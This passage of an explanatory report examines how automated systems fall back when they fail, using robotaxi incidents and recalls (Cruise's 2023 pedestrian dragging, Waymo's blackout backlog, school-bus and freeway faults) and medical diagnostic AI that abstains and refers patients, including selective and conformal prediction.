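In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers how such help could have broken down when Waymo's cars blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco. The mobile network may have failed too. The assistants may have suggested actions that the cars' own software rejected. There may also have been more requests than the assistants could handle, and Smith says companies in the industry often manage such queues badly.

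Queues grow quickly in an emergency that affects a whole city. Suppose that 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute, and that 30 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes. By the end, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five minutes. Some cars will block others, so the order in which the assistants answer also matters. Smith notes that choosing that order is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

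Remote assistance is therefore least reliable when many cars need it at once. A car that receives no answer needs somewhere safe to wait.

### Whether a stop in a live lane counts

SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach it automatically. The definition does not specify where the car must stop. According to a note, the manoeuvre will vary with the failure and the surroundings, and the car may stop "within its current travel path", leave the lane or return to a depot.

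Smith objected to this wording in a 2022 article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. If the condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system that can stop will reach it. A system that always stops in its lane would then qualify as level 4, and level 3 would no longer be a separate category.

He proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach with its driving system as it is. The expected condition is the state that a working driving system should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. The expected condition is outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the vehicle makes that impossible. Smith gives three examples of a level 4 car that stops in a live lane:

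| What happened | Expected condition | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | No |
| A deer destroys the sensors, so the car cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

Even in the third case, stopping in the lane may be the best choice left, and Smith does not want the car to drive blindly towards the shoulder. But he argues that the stop should count as a failure of the driving system. Otherwise, a developer that installed too few backup sensors would face a lower standard than one that installed enough.

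One reason to keep the SAE wording is that it covers many vehicles and types of failure, and no single stopping place is best for all of them. Another is that Smith's version requires a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. He admits that this boundary is hard to draw, since a brake actuator might belong to either.

But J3016 already relies on that boundary, and it uses the term "minimal risk condition" inconsistently. One of its notes describes a level 3 system that can reach a minimal risk condition when the road has a clear shoulder, but not when there is none. If stopping in the lane always counted, the missing shoulder would make no difference. Smith's distinction would resolve this and make it easier to record how often a driving system fails, though it would not make the stopped car any safer.

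The term is changing. In May 2026, an amendment to the draft UN regulation on automated driving replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The UN forum adopted the regulation the following month. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of J3016, is also due for revision. Smith regrets the change, but "mitigated" at least avoids implying that the remaining risk is as low as possible. Like the old term, it does not specify where a car may stop.

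### Objects that perception misses

Monitors and fallbacks both depend on the output of the perception software. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Planning software can allow for areas that the sensors cannot see, for example by assuming that a car might emerge from behind a parked lorry, but it cannot allow for a pedestrian in plain view whom the perception software has classified as empty road.

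In the earlier braking example, the monitor had to switch to the safe controller when the obstacle was 54.4 metres away. If the perception system first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres, the safe controller brakes immediately, but the car still hits the pedestrian at 36 kilometres per hour. A larger safety margin can allow for errors in a measured distance, but if the system never detects the pedestrian, the monitor, like the RSS rule, has no distance to check.

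A second type of sensor helps if it detects what the first one misses and sends its data directly to the monitor. If the monitor receives only the combined list of objects, an error in that list affects the fallback too. The car may then swerve to avoid a lorry and hit a cyclist on a shoulder that its software reported as empty.

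## Robotaxi failures on public roads, 2023 to 2026

Cruise and Waymo have run driverless taxis on American streets. Their failures show that a safety function can injure someone while working as designed, and that a fault can persist after a company has tested and installed a fix. Neither company has published a formal proof that its driving software is safe, so the failures are not evidence that such a proof was wrong.

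### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the company's most serious crash from reports by a law firm and an engineering consultancy, both hired by Cruise.

At 9.29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

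The Cruise software's model of the scene was wrong or incomplete at almost every step. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | What the software calculated | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 s before | The pedestrian would leave the car's lane in time | She did, but then stopped in the next lane |
| 4.8 s before | Her path and the Nissan's crossed, but the software did not consider a collision | The Nissan hit her 1.9 s later |
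| 2.0 s before | No pedestrian to track, apart from brief detections | She was still in contact with the Nissan, a few feet away |
| Impact | Something had hit the side of the car | The front bumper had hit her |
| 1.8 s after | The car could pull over to a lane further out | She was under the car, which was already in the outermost lane |
| 5.8 s after | A wheel was slipping | Her legs were making it slip |

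The car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was still in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. When she came back into the lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. Immediate braking would have prevented the collision. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

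At a lower speed, the car could have stopped in time despite the delay. If it had stayed at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been about 6 metres further back when she reappeared, with nearly 13 metres to stop. Even with the same half-second delay and braking at only 5 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 7 metres.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath, and moved off again a twentieth of a second later. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the software either kept the car still or pulled it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, how severe the impact seemed and which part of the car it affected. The software classed this impact as a side collision, so it pulled the car over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 kilometres per hour).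 Cruise later said that a mapping error had contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The engineering consultancy found no hardware or software fault. Pulling over was the car's normal way of reaching a minimal risk condition.

Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. A check on the car's own motion detected the slipping wheel about four seconds after the car had moved off, and brought the car gradually to a stop. The software never linked the slip to a person, but without this check the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

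### The recall and Koopman's lessons

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless systems. In a software recall, a company formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, and usually updates the cars remotely. Cruise said that with the update, the car in the October collision would have stayed still afterward.

Cruise also estimated that the original fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet driving a million miles a year would average one such collision every 10 to 100 years.

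The update changed only what the car did after a collision. It did not address the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in the crosswalk, although NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, partly because Cruise had ceased operations (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). It had analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries.

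Koopman's recommendations in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) go further than the recall. A car should not accelerate towards a pedestrian on the prediction that the way will be clear. It should slow down when a collision is likely in the next lane, even if it cannot predict where the people involved will end up. After a collision, it should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Koopman adds that a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging.

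A car that waits in place after a collision may block a lane. San Francisco officials had complained for months that robotaxis obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the immediate pull-over partly in response to these complaints, although this reason does not appear in the investigation reports.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash, but nobody mentioned it in those meetings. Cruise relied on a video to show it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The law firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but Koopman advises readers to assume that reports commissioned by Cruise present the facts in its favour.

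### Whether a proof would have prevented the dragging

The collision-avoidance proofs for cruise control and highway driving would not have ruled out the dragging, because they do not cover what a car does after a collision. Pek and Althoff's check on emergency paths would probably have accepted the pull-over, because the software was not tracking anyone under the car.

Pek and Althoff's method might have helped several seconds earlier by slowing the car. Koopman notes that the pedestrian could have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's lane. A planner that allowed for this would have kept the car slow enough to stop, which would also have helped when the Nissan threw her into that lane. However, the method allows only for movements within the traffic rules, and the pedestrian was crossing against the signal, so whether it would have slowed the car would depend on how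 engineers had written the rule for pedestrians.

A much narrower property would have prevented the dragging itself:

*After any contact, the commanded speed stays at zero until a remote assistant releases the car.*

This property involves only the commanded speed and two yes-or-no variables, one for contact and one for release, so engineers could prove that ordinary control code satisfies it without defining a pedestrian in pixels. The Cruise car registered the contact and was wrong only about where it had occurred.

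The same rule would also keep a car stopped on a railway crossing, or in front of fast traffic, until remote staff answered, so the rule's safety depends on how quickly they respond.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo was operating about 1,000 cars. Many of the cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing at junctions, some in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

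Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and the blackout created a backlog of these requests. The delayed answers added to the congestion.

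Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout it paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal. Waymo did not publish how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

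Asking for help is a sensible fallback for a single uncertain car. Suppose each of 1,000 cars spends 1 per cent of its time waiting for an answer, and the cars need help independently of one another. On average, ten cars are waiting, and the chance that more than 30 are waiting at a given moment is less than one in ten million. A company that staffed its assistance centre on that basis could have short queues for years.

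A blackout removes the independence, because all the cars encounter dark signals on the same evening. If they spend 30 per cent of their time waiting, 300 cars stand still at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or overloads many units that would normally fail separately. In San Francisco, the cars all depended on the same remote staff, and perhaps also on the same mobile network to connect with them.

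Collision-avoidance proofs cover one car at a time, so they would not reveal this problem. Every stationary car could satisfy its proven safety property while the fleet blocked a fire engine. Engineers could write a property for the whole fleet, such as "waiting cars never block a junction for more than one minute". To prove it, they would have to assume a minimum number of assistants, a working network and a maximum number of simultaneous requests. A citywide blackout could make all three assumptions false.

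### What Waymo's critics wanted changed

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that some self-driving experts suspected, as Smith did, that a mobile network failure had contributed to the problem along with the backlog. Waymo cited only the surge in requests and declined to answer further questions from Axios.

Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard of Waymo cars blocking some emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to have the cars removed. Waymo complied, but Lurie wanted it to be more proactive and to set up a direct line to the city.

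Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued that power cuts are common enough in California to plan for. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted regulators to require companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. Both argued that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

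Their argument for permits based on fleet size is strong, because the same confirmation rule had caused little trouble in a smaller fleet. Waymo's update should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but it may do less after an earthquake, when cars could encounter collapsed walls and closed streets instead of dark signals. Drivers treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they have no similar standard rule for these obstacles.

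A car could also limit the harm from an unanswered request by sending the request before it enters a junction, so that the car waits at the line rather than in the middle. It could also act without a reply after a set time, though this would remove the human check when the car is least certain.

### School buses and a fix that passed validation

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency thought it highly likely that similar events had happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

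Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature meant to keep the company's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused the problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

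Formal verification might have found this fault before the release. If engineers write both rules as formulas, a solver can search for a state in which one rule requires the car to stay and the other requires it to move. A sound search would cover every prediction the software could produce, including new ones that the older version never made, whereas testing with the old predictions would not reveal the conflict. However, the method requires explicit rules, and much of Waymo's planner is a neural network.

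Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, "following successful validation", and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked the fault to 12 police citations, all from before the update was complete, and to no collisions.

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations by 1 December, the latest of them after Waymo's stated fix. Education Week (2026) reported that incidents there had reached 23 by January. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault it repaired, so at least eight of the 20 in Austin probably had another cause.

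The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

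The new priority between the two rules could not have prevented this, because the person who was supposed to resolve the car's uncertainty made the error. A proof that the car never starts moving while its software classifies the bus as active might not have prevented it either, because that classification was uncertain. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm before a car passes a possible school bus, but this would double the number of answers needed and make a backlog more likely.

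### NHTSA's query into the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. A recall query reviews whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said it had completed the software update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total number is concealed in the public filing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

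The later incidents show that the update did not eliminate the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update, whereas nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the following twelve, the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters even though most of the incidents occurred after the update. The fleet also grew during that year, so the rate per encounter with a school bus would have fallen further.

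Successful validation is also weak evidence when failures are rare. Software that wrongly passes one stopped bus in 500 would still complete 100 independent test encounters without a mistake 82 per cent of the time. Waymo would need about 1,500 such encounters without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 500. The recall report does not describe Waymo's tests, so their strength is unknown.

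### Floods, closed freeway lanes and police signals

In May 2026, Waymo reported a flood-related fault in a recall covering 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, the perception software could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, but the car would only slow down before driving into the water. NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo restricted where and in what weather the cars could drive while it developed a permanent fix.

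Freeway construction zones led to repeated repairs:

- **April 2026:** Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.
- **May 2026:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
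- **June 2026:** Waymo installed a software update and began to return to freeways on 25 June.
- **October and November 2026:** Waymo recorded another 11 incidents involving closed lanes, three of them on 9 November.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, the cars in the earlier events may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update addressed both possible causes and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone.

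The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But in one, police were slowing all traffic on a freeway with a rolling roadblock, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder. California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

In November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, drew on the recall documents and reported that each covered 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871, the figure in the earlier construction-zone filing. Waymo had already installed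 a fix for the hand-signal problem when it filed the recall, but had no permanent fix for the closed lanes.

### Comparing the failures

The cases differ in what failed, and therefore in what kind of evidence could have revealed the problem beforehand.

| Case | What failed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging | World model, then choice of fallback | Keep the car still after a similar collision |
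| Blackout | Shared resource | Reduce the need for confirmation |
| School buses before the update | Priority between two rules | Change the priority |
| School buses after the update | Validation of the fix, and a remote answer in one case | No citations since March, according to Waymo |
| Flooded roads | Choice of fallback | Restrict driving while developing a fix |
| Closed freeway lanes | World model and priority between hazards, then validation of the fix | Stop freeway driving |

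Several of these failures came from features that companies had added to prevent other problems. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, which is meant to keep a damaged car from blocking traffic. The feature that kept Waymo's cars out of the way of buses sent some of them past children. Remote confirmation is supposed to prevent mistakes at difficult junctions, but it left cars stopped in them. A developer that tests each feature only against the problem it was meant to solve will miss such side effects.

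In some collisions, it is unclear whether anything failed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A planner that allows for hidden pedestrians could limit the car's speed on such a street. If a child might appear 8 metres ahead, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared must stay below about 16 mph (26 kilometres per hour) to stop in time. Someone still has to decide how close to the car a child might appear, and whether every street with parked cars should have such a limit.

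Stopping freeway trips is the easiest of Waymo's remedies to check. Software can compare each planned route with a map and reject any that includes a freeway, without having to recognise cones, signs or police officers. The restriction prevents further incidents in closed freeway lanes as long as the map is correct, but passengers lose freeway trips and the underlying fault remains.

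## Diagnostic systems that abstain and refer the patient

When a diagnostic system withholds its answer, someone else has to make the diagnosis. The medical fallback is therefore a chain of steps:

1. Software checks whether the image is good enough to read.
2. If it is, the software checks whether the network is confident enough for its answer to stand.
3. If either check fails, the system refers the patient.
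4. A clinician examines the patient while treatment can still help.

Losses at each step of the referral process add up. Suppose the checks catch 90 per cent of the cases that the network would get wrong, 80 per cent of the referred patients keep their appointment, and the clinician diagnoses 90 per cent of those correctly. Only about 65 per cent of the patients whom the network would have misdiagnosed then get the right diagnosis.

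How long a referral can wait depends on the disease. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly enough for a referral to wait a few weeks, but sepsis can kill within hours. Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, built models to detect sepsis from routine blood counts that can abstain. An abstention at night helps only if a doctor is there to take over.

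### Images that are too poor to read

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) describes the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise an autonomous diagnostic AI system for the first time. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, using photographs taken at primary care clinics. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for 90.7 per cent of the others.

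The device could grade the photographs of 96.1 per cent of participants, so about one in 25 would need new photographs or a referral. The quality check did not prevent the device from missing 12.8 per cent of patients with disease, because their photographs had passed the check.

Rejection rates can be much higher elsewhere. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) covers 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The algorithm rejected 20.9 per cent of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1 per cent. A clinic that had planned for the American trial's rejection rate would face more than five times as many ungradable cases.

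A quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports on 686 eyes photographed at a community health centre. Human graders found 50 of them unreadable, but the AI system rejected only four of these and gave a result for the other 46. Those 46 included all 21 cases in which the patient had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that may itself need treatment.

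### X-rays that are clearly normal

ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others. Sectra, which bought Oxipit in April 2026, states on its page *Oxipit* that ChestLink was the first autonomous chest X-ray product to receive a European Class IIb certificate, in 2022.

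*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Morton (2023), in *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, identifies the tool as ChestLink. The tool sent 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8 per cent of all the X-rays.

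Engineers call this approach selective prediction. The model answers when its confidence is high and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

In the Danish study, the tool labelled 130 patients' X-rays normal and was wrong about ten of them. Its coverage was 8.5 per cent and its selective risk 7.7 per cent. The selective risk was this high despite a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent because 72 per cent of the patients had an abnormal X-ray, so even a few misses made up a large part of the small group it labelled normal. Many abnormalities on an X-ray are harmless, and only one of the ten missed X-rays showed a critical finding.

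The reverse can also happen. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of systems that sort X-rays into normal and abnormal. The table uses its counts for four of them.

| Setting | Coverage | Selective risk | Abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Dutch hospitals | 53% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
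| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Indian health system | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |

In the Indian study, only one "normal" report in 1,000 was wrong, but the system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Because 0.3 per cent of the patients had an abnormal X-ray, a system that called everyone normal would have had a selective risk of 0.3 per cent. A hospital therefore needs to know the share of disease missed as well as the selective risk.

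Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but only two of the 11 studies they reviewed followed patients prospectively. Vasilev is also the first author of the most favourable study, which reported a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent on 575,549 X-rays.

Coverage also depends on the patients and the threshold. In the Danish study, the tool cleared 11.6 per cent of outpatients' X-rays, according to RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* describes a later study by Plesner of X-rays with no important findings. The AI tool could clear 24.5 per cent of these if allowed to miss 0.1 per cent of the X-rays with important findings, 47.1 per cent if allowed to miss 1 per cent, but only 52.7 per cent if allowed to miss 2 per cent. Plesner warned that the tool's mistakes were, on average,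 potentially more serious for patients than those of radiologists, who also know the patient's symptoms.

### Disease among the confident answers

A network's confidence usually comes from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Many systems summarise these as entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly divided. With two possible answers, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99–1 split has 0.08.

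Abstaining on a few cases can remove a substantial share of the errors. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a model that made 34 errors on 1,000 images. The model withheld 18 answers because of low confidence or high entropy, and 12 of those were wrong. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers not withheld, fell from 3.40 to 2.24 per cent. But the other 22 errors passed the check, so a clinician would have received them as confident answers. The result is exploratory because there is no record of which images Alshamlan used to choose the thresholds.

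Abstention is less reassuring when the images differ from the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to find abnormalities in images of the digestive tract and averaged their predictions. They used 837 images of the same resolution for training and validation, then tested on 5,909 images with other resolutions, which a change of equipment might produce.

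Accuracy was 0.683 on all the test images and 0.852 on the 25 per cent with the lowest entropy. In this low-entropy group, specificity, the share of normal images correctly cleared, reached 0.985, but sensitivity was only 0.611. Sensitivity on all images was lower still, and the study reports it as 0.417 in one place and 0.461 in another.

These figures imply that about 525 of the roughly 1,480 confident cases were abnormal, and that the networks called about 204 of those normal. They called about 14 normal images abnormal. Nearly one in five confident "normal" answers was therefore wrong. When an image contains no sign of an abnormality that the network can recognise, the network gives a confident "normal" rather than a doubtful one.

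An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because the most confident 25 per cent of answers were all correct when the training and test images came from the same mix of resolutions. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues suggest that each site use its own data to choose a coverage that keeps sensitivity above a set minimum. If no coverage achieves that, the system should refer every patient.

Abstention worked better in a study of liver tumours, but largely because it excluded the small ones. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three networks on CT scans of 103 patients and tested them on scans from other hospitals. The best network missed the tumour entirely in 28.8 per cent of 118 test cases. When they withheld the 30 per cent of cases with the lowest confidence,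 this fell to 7.2 per cent of the remaining cases.

The 35 withheld cases had a median tumour volume of 1.9 millilitres, compared with 27 millilitres for the cases kept. Small tumours, which may be the easiest to treat, therefore still depended on the radiologist. In 22 of the 35 cases, the network had marked no tumour at all. Withholding those cases was easy in this test because every patient had a tumour. In practice, healthy patients would also have empty results. A hospital would have to refer every patient with an empty result or accept that some of them have small tumours.

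One of the three networks, a transformer, was often most confident when it was completely wrong. In those cases, its highest predicted probability for any point in the scan averaged about 0.98. Its threshold also did not carry over between sites. A setting that kept 70 per cent of cases in one dataset kept only 40.7 per cent in the other, which would have nearly doubled the share of cases referred.

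### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses data from patients with known diagnoses to guarantee an error rate, which a confidence threshold alone does not do. It needs only the outputs from the network itself, so it also works for networks too large for a verifier.

Suppose that a hospital has 99 such patients, none of whom the network saw in training, and accepts an error rate of 10 per cent. For each patient, engineers calculate the score

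s = 1 − (probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis).

The threshold q is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that patient's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The list includes the correct diagnosis if the score is among the lowest 90, so the chance of including it is 90 in 100. Ties can only raise this chance. With n other patients and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

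If q is 0.7, for example, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. When the network rates a skin image as 55 per cent melanoma, 40 per cent harmless mole and 5 per cent something else, the list has two diagnoses and the system refers the patient. If the network gives "harmless mole" a probability of 95 per cent, the list has only that diagnosis and the system can answer.

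Statisticians also call the 90 per cent "coverage", which here means the share of patients whose list contains the correct diagnosis. This share is an average over all patients, so a method can reach 90 per cent and still fail for everyone in a particular group. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have an unusual anatomy and none of their lists contains the correct diagnosis. If the lists are right for 900 of the other 950, the overall rate is still 90 per cent.

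A system can meet a target of being right 90 per cent of the time and still miss everyone who is ill. If 5 per cent of the people in a screening programme have the disease, a system that always lists only "healthy" is right 95 per cent of the time. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis or group, but they need to know which groups matter and have enough patients in each.

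The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases the system answers itself. Suppose the system lists two diagnoses for 500 of 1,000 patients, always including the right one, and refers them. If the other 500 get a single diagnosis and it is right for 400 of them, the overall rate is again 90 per cent, but one in five of the system's own answers is wrong.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because a patient scanned on a new machine no longer comes from the same population as the first 99. The true rate might fall to 70 per cent while the threshold stays the same, and the calculation would not detect the drop. In the endoscopy study, accuracy was 0.966 when training and test images came from the same mix and 0.683 when they did not. A hospital can recalibrate with new patients, but it first has to notice the change and then wait for reliable diagnoses.

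### Switching to an anatomical atlas

Some systems can fall back on other software instead of a person. *A Dempster-Shafer approach to trustworthy AI* (Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues, 2022) describes one for MRI scans of fetal brains. A neural network labels each voxel, a small cube of the scan, as background or one of eight tissue types. The fallback fits an atlas, a set of labelled reference brains, to the scan. The atlas is usually less precise than the network, but it rarely puts a tissue in an impossible place.

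The fail-safe enforces written rules about anatomy. For each tissue, it takes the region marked by the atlas, adds a safety margin, and forbids that label everywhere else. It then processes each voxel as follows:

1. Mix the network's probabilities with a tiny share ε of the atlas's.
2. Set the probability of every forbidden label to zero.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

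Suppose the network is certain that a voxel belongs to the cerebellum, but the voxel lies far outside the permitted region. The atlas gives an 80 per cent probability to white matter and 20 per cent to grey matter. With ε at 0.001, the mixture is 99.9 per cent cerebellum, 0.08 per cent white matter and 0.02 per cent grey matter. Removing the cerebellum and rescaling leaves 80 per cent white matter and 20 per cent grey matter, as in the atlas. If the network had given even 10 per cent to a permitted label, that label would have been the most probable after rescaling, because the atlas has so little weight in the mixture.

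Fidon and colleagues tested the system on 540 scans from 13 hospitals. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100 per cent when two outlines match exactly. For fetuses with spina bifida scanned at hospitals that had supplied no training data, the fail-safe raised a standard network's average score from 75.2 to 78.0 per cent. A measure of the largest boundary errors fell from 4.5 to 2.8 millimetres. Experts also rated 50 scans for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 5. The fail-safe raised the rating by more than 0.32 for 33 scans and lowered it by more than 0.32 for none.

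By construction, the system never places a tissue outside the region that the atlas and margin allow. But this protects the patient only if the atlas resembles the patient's brain, and atlases existed only for normal brains and for spina bifida. For fetuses with other abnormalities, scanned at hospitals that had supplied training data, the score fell from 83.6 to 83.3 per cent. In a brain with an unusual shape, the fail-safe could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

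Fidon and colleagues suggest recording an incident whenever the fail-safe discards a large part of the network's output, even if the fallback handles the case well. Engineers could then add these scans to the training data.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can output a confidence level in words or numbers, but this may be of little use for deciding when to abstain. Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which drugs older emergency patients should stop taking. Only 47 per cent of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct.

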